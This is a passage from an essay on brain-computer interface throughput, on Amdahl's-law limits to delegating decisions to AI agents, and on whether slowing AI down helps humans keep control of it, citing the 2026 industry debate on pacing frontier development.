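Devices that need no surgery are much slower. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested a headband on 48 people without disabilities. They moved the pointer by tensing the forehead and glancing sideways, and clicked by tensing the jaw, so the headband picked up mostly muscle and eye signals. The difficulty of reaching a target of width w at distance d is

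log₂(d/w + 1) bits.

Hitting a target seven times its own width away takes 3 bits. At the average rates for movements along a line, people needed about half a second to hit it with the mouse and almost nine seconds with the headband. They had trained with the headband for about an hour, so longer practice might narrow the difference. Pino and colleagues review other devices that don't need implants, which reached between 0.12 and 0.82 bits a second.

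| Device and task | Bits per second | How the bits are counted |
|---|---|---|
| Headband, pointing | 0.35–0.43 | Distance and precision |
| Mouse, same test | 5.2–6.0 | Distance and precision |
| Implant, handwriting | 1.5 | 1 bit a character |
| Implant, finger typing | 1.8 | 1 bit a character |
| Implant, speech (62 words a minute) | 5.2 | 1 bit a character, 5 to a word |
| Neuralink implant, speech | 6.3 | 1 bit a character, 5 to a word |
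| Neuralink implant, cursor | 11.3 | Grid of targets |
| Mouse, Neuralink's engineers | about 10 | Grid of targets |

A computer mouse scores about 10 on Neuralink's grid but between 5 and 6 in the test by Pino and colleagues, so comparing scores across the two tests doesn't show that Neuralink's implant is twice as fast as a mouse.

The implant maker Paradromics reports a much higher rate, more than 200 bits a second, and says this is 10 to 20 times what clinical trials by BrainGate or Neuralink have shown. But its benchmark measures how much information the device collects, whereas the trials measured what people managed to select or write.

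### Recording more and saying more

Jiang separates three things that people tend to conflate when they talk about an implant's bandwidth: how much neural activity it can record, how many different brain states software can tell apart in the recording, and how much of that the user confirms as what she wants to say or do. He argues that they grow at different rates, and that the last will eventually lag far behind.

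A better implant could transmit more words without expressing more of what the user meant. For example, a man dictating a reply to his brother may have "idiot", "friend" and "brother" all active in his language system before he settles on one, and the implant could detect and send all three. Similarly, Jiang points out that people prepare movements and then cancel them, and that software may detect an emotion before the person is willing to express it.

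Recording more data from the brain still helps at first. It reduces errors, saves people the effort of moving, and lets software predict words so that the user makes fewer selections. Angle compares the brain to a car's number plate, which carries little information but which police need a detailed photograph to read. An implant may have to record far more than ten bits a second to recover ten bits a second reliably. These gains matter a great deal to someone who cannot speak, even if they never make communication faster than ordinary speech.

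Jiang doubts that the body holds back a faster stream of thought, partly on evolutionary grounds. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume while the frequencies of their rhythms hardly changed, possibly because brains have to keep time with muscles, whose basic proteins also stayed much the same. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a rhythm's frequency doesn't measure how much information it carries. Jiang acknowledges that the size of any hidden stream "remains an empirical question", because all existing measurements come from people acting through their bodies.

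Today's implants can't yet test Zheng and Meister's prediction, because they mostly decode attempts to write, speak or move, which the brain already does at the body's pace. A good test would be for someone to compose text at, say, 600 words a minute, then read it and confirm that it is what she meant. That would be 50 bits a second and would count strongly against the prediction. The record of 11.32 bits a second on a grid task does not, because it is well within the range of the tasks they collected.

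A faster output channel would do little for someone who supervises agents. The engineer with 13 agents spends only 30 seconds of each five-minute check giving the instruction, and the rest reading and deciding. If an implant eliminated those 30 seconds, she could supervise 14 agents instead of 13. Musk recognises that receiving information can also be too slow, at least between people, since he says the listener would also need an implant to absorb the signals fast enough.

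### Leaving decisions to AI

Neuralink has already combined its implant with delegation. In a prototype, a man who can no longer move or speak thinks "Hey, Neuralink" followed by a task, and Musk's AI model Grok operates the computer for him. At 75 words a minute, a ten-word request takes eight seconds, even if the task requires hundreds of clicks.

How much time delegation saves depends on how much of the work people keep. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, 10 of which they spend making decisions. AI then takes over the other 90 days of work and does it 50 times faster, in 1.8 days. The project now takes 11.8 days, so it runs 8.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

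speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

Here h is the share of the original time that went to work people still do themselves, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest.

| Who decides | AI's speed | People's days | AI's days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50× | 10 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| People | 1,000× | 10 | 0.09 | 9.9 |
| People and AI, half each | 50× | 5 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| People one decision in ten, AI the rest | 50× | 1 | 1.98 | 34 |
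| AI | 50× | 0 | 2 | 50 |

As long as people spend 10 days deciding, no AI can make the project more than ten times faster. Handing over half of the decisions would speed it up more than making the AI twenty times faster. An implant that made people's output instantaneous would also help little. If output takes a tenth of their decision time, as it does for the engineer, the implant would cut the 10 days to 9 and raise the speed-up from 8.5 to 9.3.

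Running several projects at once keeps the AI busy while people think, but they can still finish only one project every ten days.

Better decisions save time in a different way, by reducing restarts. Suppose a bad decision forces everyone to start the project again. If people decide well 60% of the time, they need 1.67 attempts on average, or 19.7 days. At 90%, they need 1.11 attempts, or 13.1 days. The project is 1.5 times faster, although nobody decides more quickly.

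However, an AI that makes all the decisions needs only two days per attempt, so it would finish sooner on average than the people who decide well 90% of the time if more than about 15% of its attempts succeed. Repeated attempts work if failures do no harm and someone can easily recognise a success, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests, but they don't work for a bridge.

### Control without instructions

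The table counts days but doesn't measure whether anyone likes the result. Suppose a woman asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to her uncle's funeral, and that flight lands two hours after the service. If the agent books it, it has followed her instruction, but she misses the funeral. To act on her aim, the agent would have to rule out that flight without being told to.

Delegation preserves a person's control only if the agent acts on her aims in the many cases where she gave no instruction. A good result alone doesn't show that it does. A bus and a taxi may both take a passenger home, but if she moves house, only the taxi will change where it goes. An agent that makes sensible choices for the average customer is more like the bus, and its user may not notice that it isn't following her aims until she wants something unusual.

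The agent therefore needs information about her that isn't in her request. It could have gathered this over years, so ten bits a second need not be a serious obstacle. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person taking in information at about that rate, nonstop for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A record of everything she ever deliberately said or did would be about as small. But such a record can't show what she would want in a situation she has never considered, and it may contain opinions she picked up from the tool itself, as some users of writing assistants did.

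For those cases the agent has to ask, and its questions take up her time. Suppose it makes 1,000 choices a day without instructions, and 990 of them are what she would have wanted. If she can't tell which ten are wrong, she has to check all 1,000. If the agent can point out the 30 it is least sure about, and these include nine of the ten mistakes, she can correct those nine by checking only 30 choices. The tenth is the dangerous one because the agent was confident about it, and no increase in her bit rate would bring it to her attention.

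Angle also objects that people often want to do things themselves. Telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing, and he thinks paralysed people shouldn't have to hand over their movements to an AI permanently. He has a commercial interest, since he sells implants that would let them keep control, but the point is sound. Swinging the club herself is part of what someone who wants to play golf is after, so an agent that plays the round for her has failed however well it scores.

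### Slowing the process down

By the data-rate theorem, steering a process that runs at half speed takes only half the bit rate. People also get more time to react. If a company takes two weeks to notice and correct a problem that doubles every four days, the problem grows to 11 times its original size. At half the speed, it doubles every eight days and grows to only 3.4 times its original size. An implant would help here only if slow output caused the delay.

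This holds only for errors that come from the process itself. If a company runs its security agents at half speed, its attackers won't slow down. And the extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for problems.

Slowing AI down can also add little time to a project. If people still make the decisions in the 100-day project, running the AI at 25 times human speed instead of 50 lengthens the work by 15%, from 11.8 days to 13.6. If AI makes all the decisions, the time doubles from two days to four. People who have delegated the most therefore lose the most from a slowdown, and would probably resist it the most.

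The best-known call for a slower pace in 2026 concerns the development of new models, not the speed of agents already running. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed and promised to do the same, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Musk's support is consistent with his interest in implants, since a faster channel and slower machines would both reduce the mismatch he worries about.

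Others objected. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

Zuckerberg's example is itself a slowdown, so he and Amodei seem to disagree about whether companies should slow down together. This matters for the argument about errors because a company that slows down alone makes its own systems easier to supervise, but everyone else still has to cope with whatever the fastest company releases. Outside evaluators alone don't slow companies down. They would help more if people lack information about the systems than if people lack time.

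### Will the gap grow?

According to the ceiling view, the gap between people and AI grows as machines get faster. Musk compares a machine's terabits a second with the few bits a second that people produce, but this can't be the right comparison. Zheng and Meister mention that people get anxious when their home network drops below 100 megabits a second. That is ten million times a person's throughput, yet people don't lose control of their lives to their home network. A large ratio matters only if the extra bits are used to decide things that people care about and would have wanted to decide themselves.

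The ceiling view does better if we compare how quickly decisions turn into results. When AI works 50 times faster than people, a project takes about six times as long if people make the decisions as it does if AI makes them. When AI works 1,000 times faster, it takes about a hundred times as long. This gap grows with machine speed and gives companies a strong incentive to take people out of the decisions. But in this calculation, people are slower because they spend ten days deciding, and typing need take up only a small part of that time.

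The rich-options reply leads to a more hopeful prediction from the same numbers. A project that used to take people 100 days now takes them about 10, and they still make every decision. People can get more of what they want, even though the gap between them and AI working alone has widened. The parent with the broken swing doesn't mind that a machine could write a million petitions a second, as long as her petition expresses what she means, though she may mind a great deal if she is competing with the machine for the council's attention.

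If the judgment reply is right, the gap depends on who chooses better, which varies with the task. In correspondence chess, machines seem to have caught up with their users' judgment, and experiments on AI research suggest that they may do so wherever results are quick to test. Speed alone doesn't make a machine a better judge of what people want. This view also implies that an implant would only let a person who chooses badly make more bad choices.

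Companies that log their coding agents' work could test these predictions now, without waiting for better implants. Some programmers type twice as fast as others. If output speed limits how much a person can steer, the faster typists should be able to run about twice as many agents to the same standard. If judgment is the limit, experience with the software should predict how many agents a person can run much better than typing speed does. Experienced programmers may also type faster, so the companies would have to account for that.

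### Snails on the highway

Zheng and Meister expect people to give up some activities altogether. Engineers designed roads and intersections for drivers who process ten bits a second. Once the last human driver has retired, they write, we can rebuild the roads for machines that process kilobits a second. They say people should then stay out of such places because they would be too slow.

They expect machines to excel at every task people now perform because computing power doubles every two years. This is a weak argument, because speed alone didn't make the early StarCraft programs good players. Machines may well come to drive better than people everywhere, but that would take more than faster hardware.

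Fast surroundings don't always require a high bit rate either. Zheng and Meister estimated the throughput of a tethered fly from measurements of how it tried to turn when its surroundings rotated, and got 0.62 bits a second. They caution that this covers only one dimension of flight and that an untethered fly may do better. They also say that people need their full ten bits a second only in the worst situations, because the world around them usually changes much more slowly. A person in a fast environment could still live at that slower pace if machines handled the fast part.

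Airline passengers already choose only their destination and leave the flying to others, because an aircraft travelling at 800 kilometres an hour is too fast for most of them to fly. If roads change as Zheng and Meister predict, people will probably stop driving but keep using the roads. The snail is also a poor comparison because people, unlike the snail, can still decide whether to rebuild the roads for machines and whether to leave room for someone who wants to walk.
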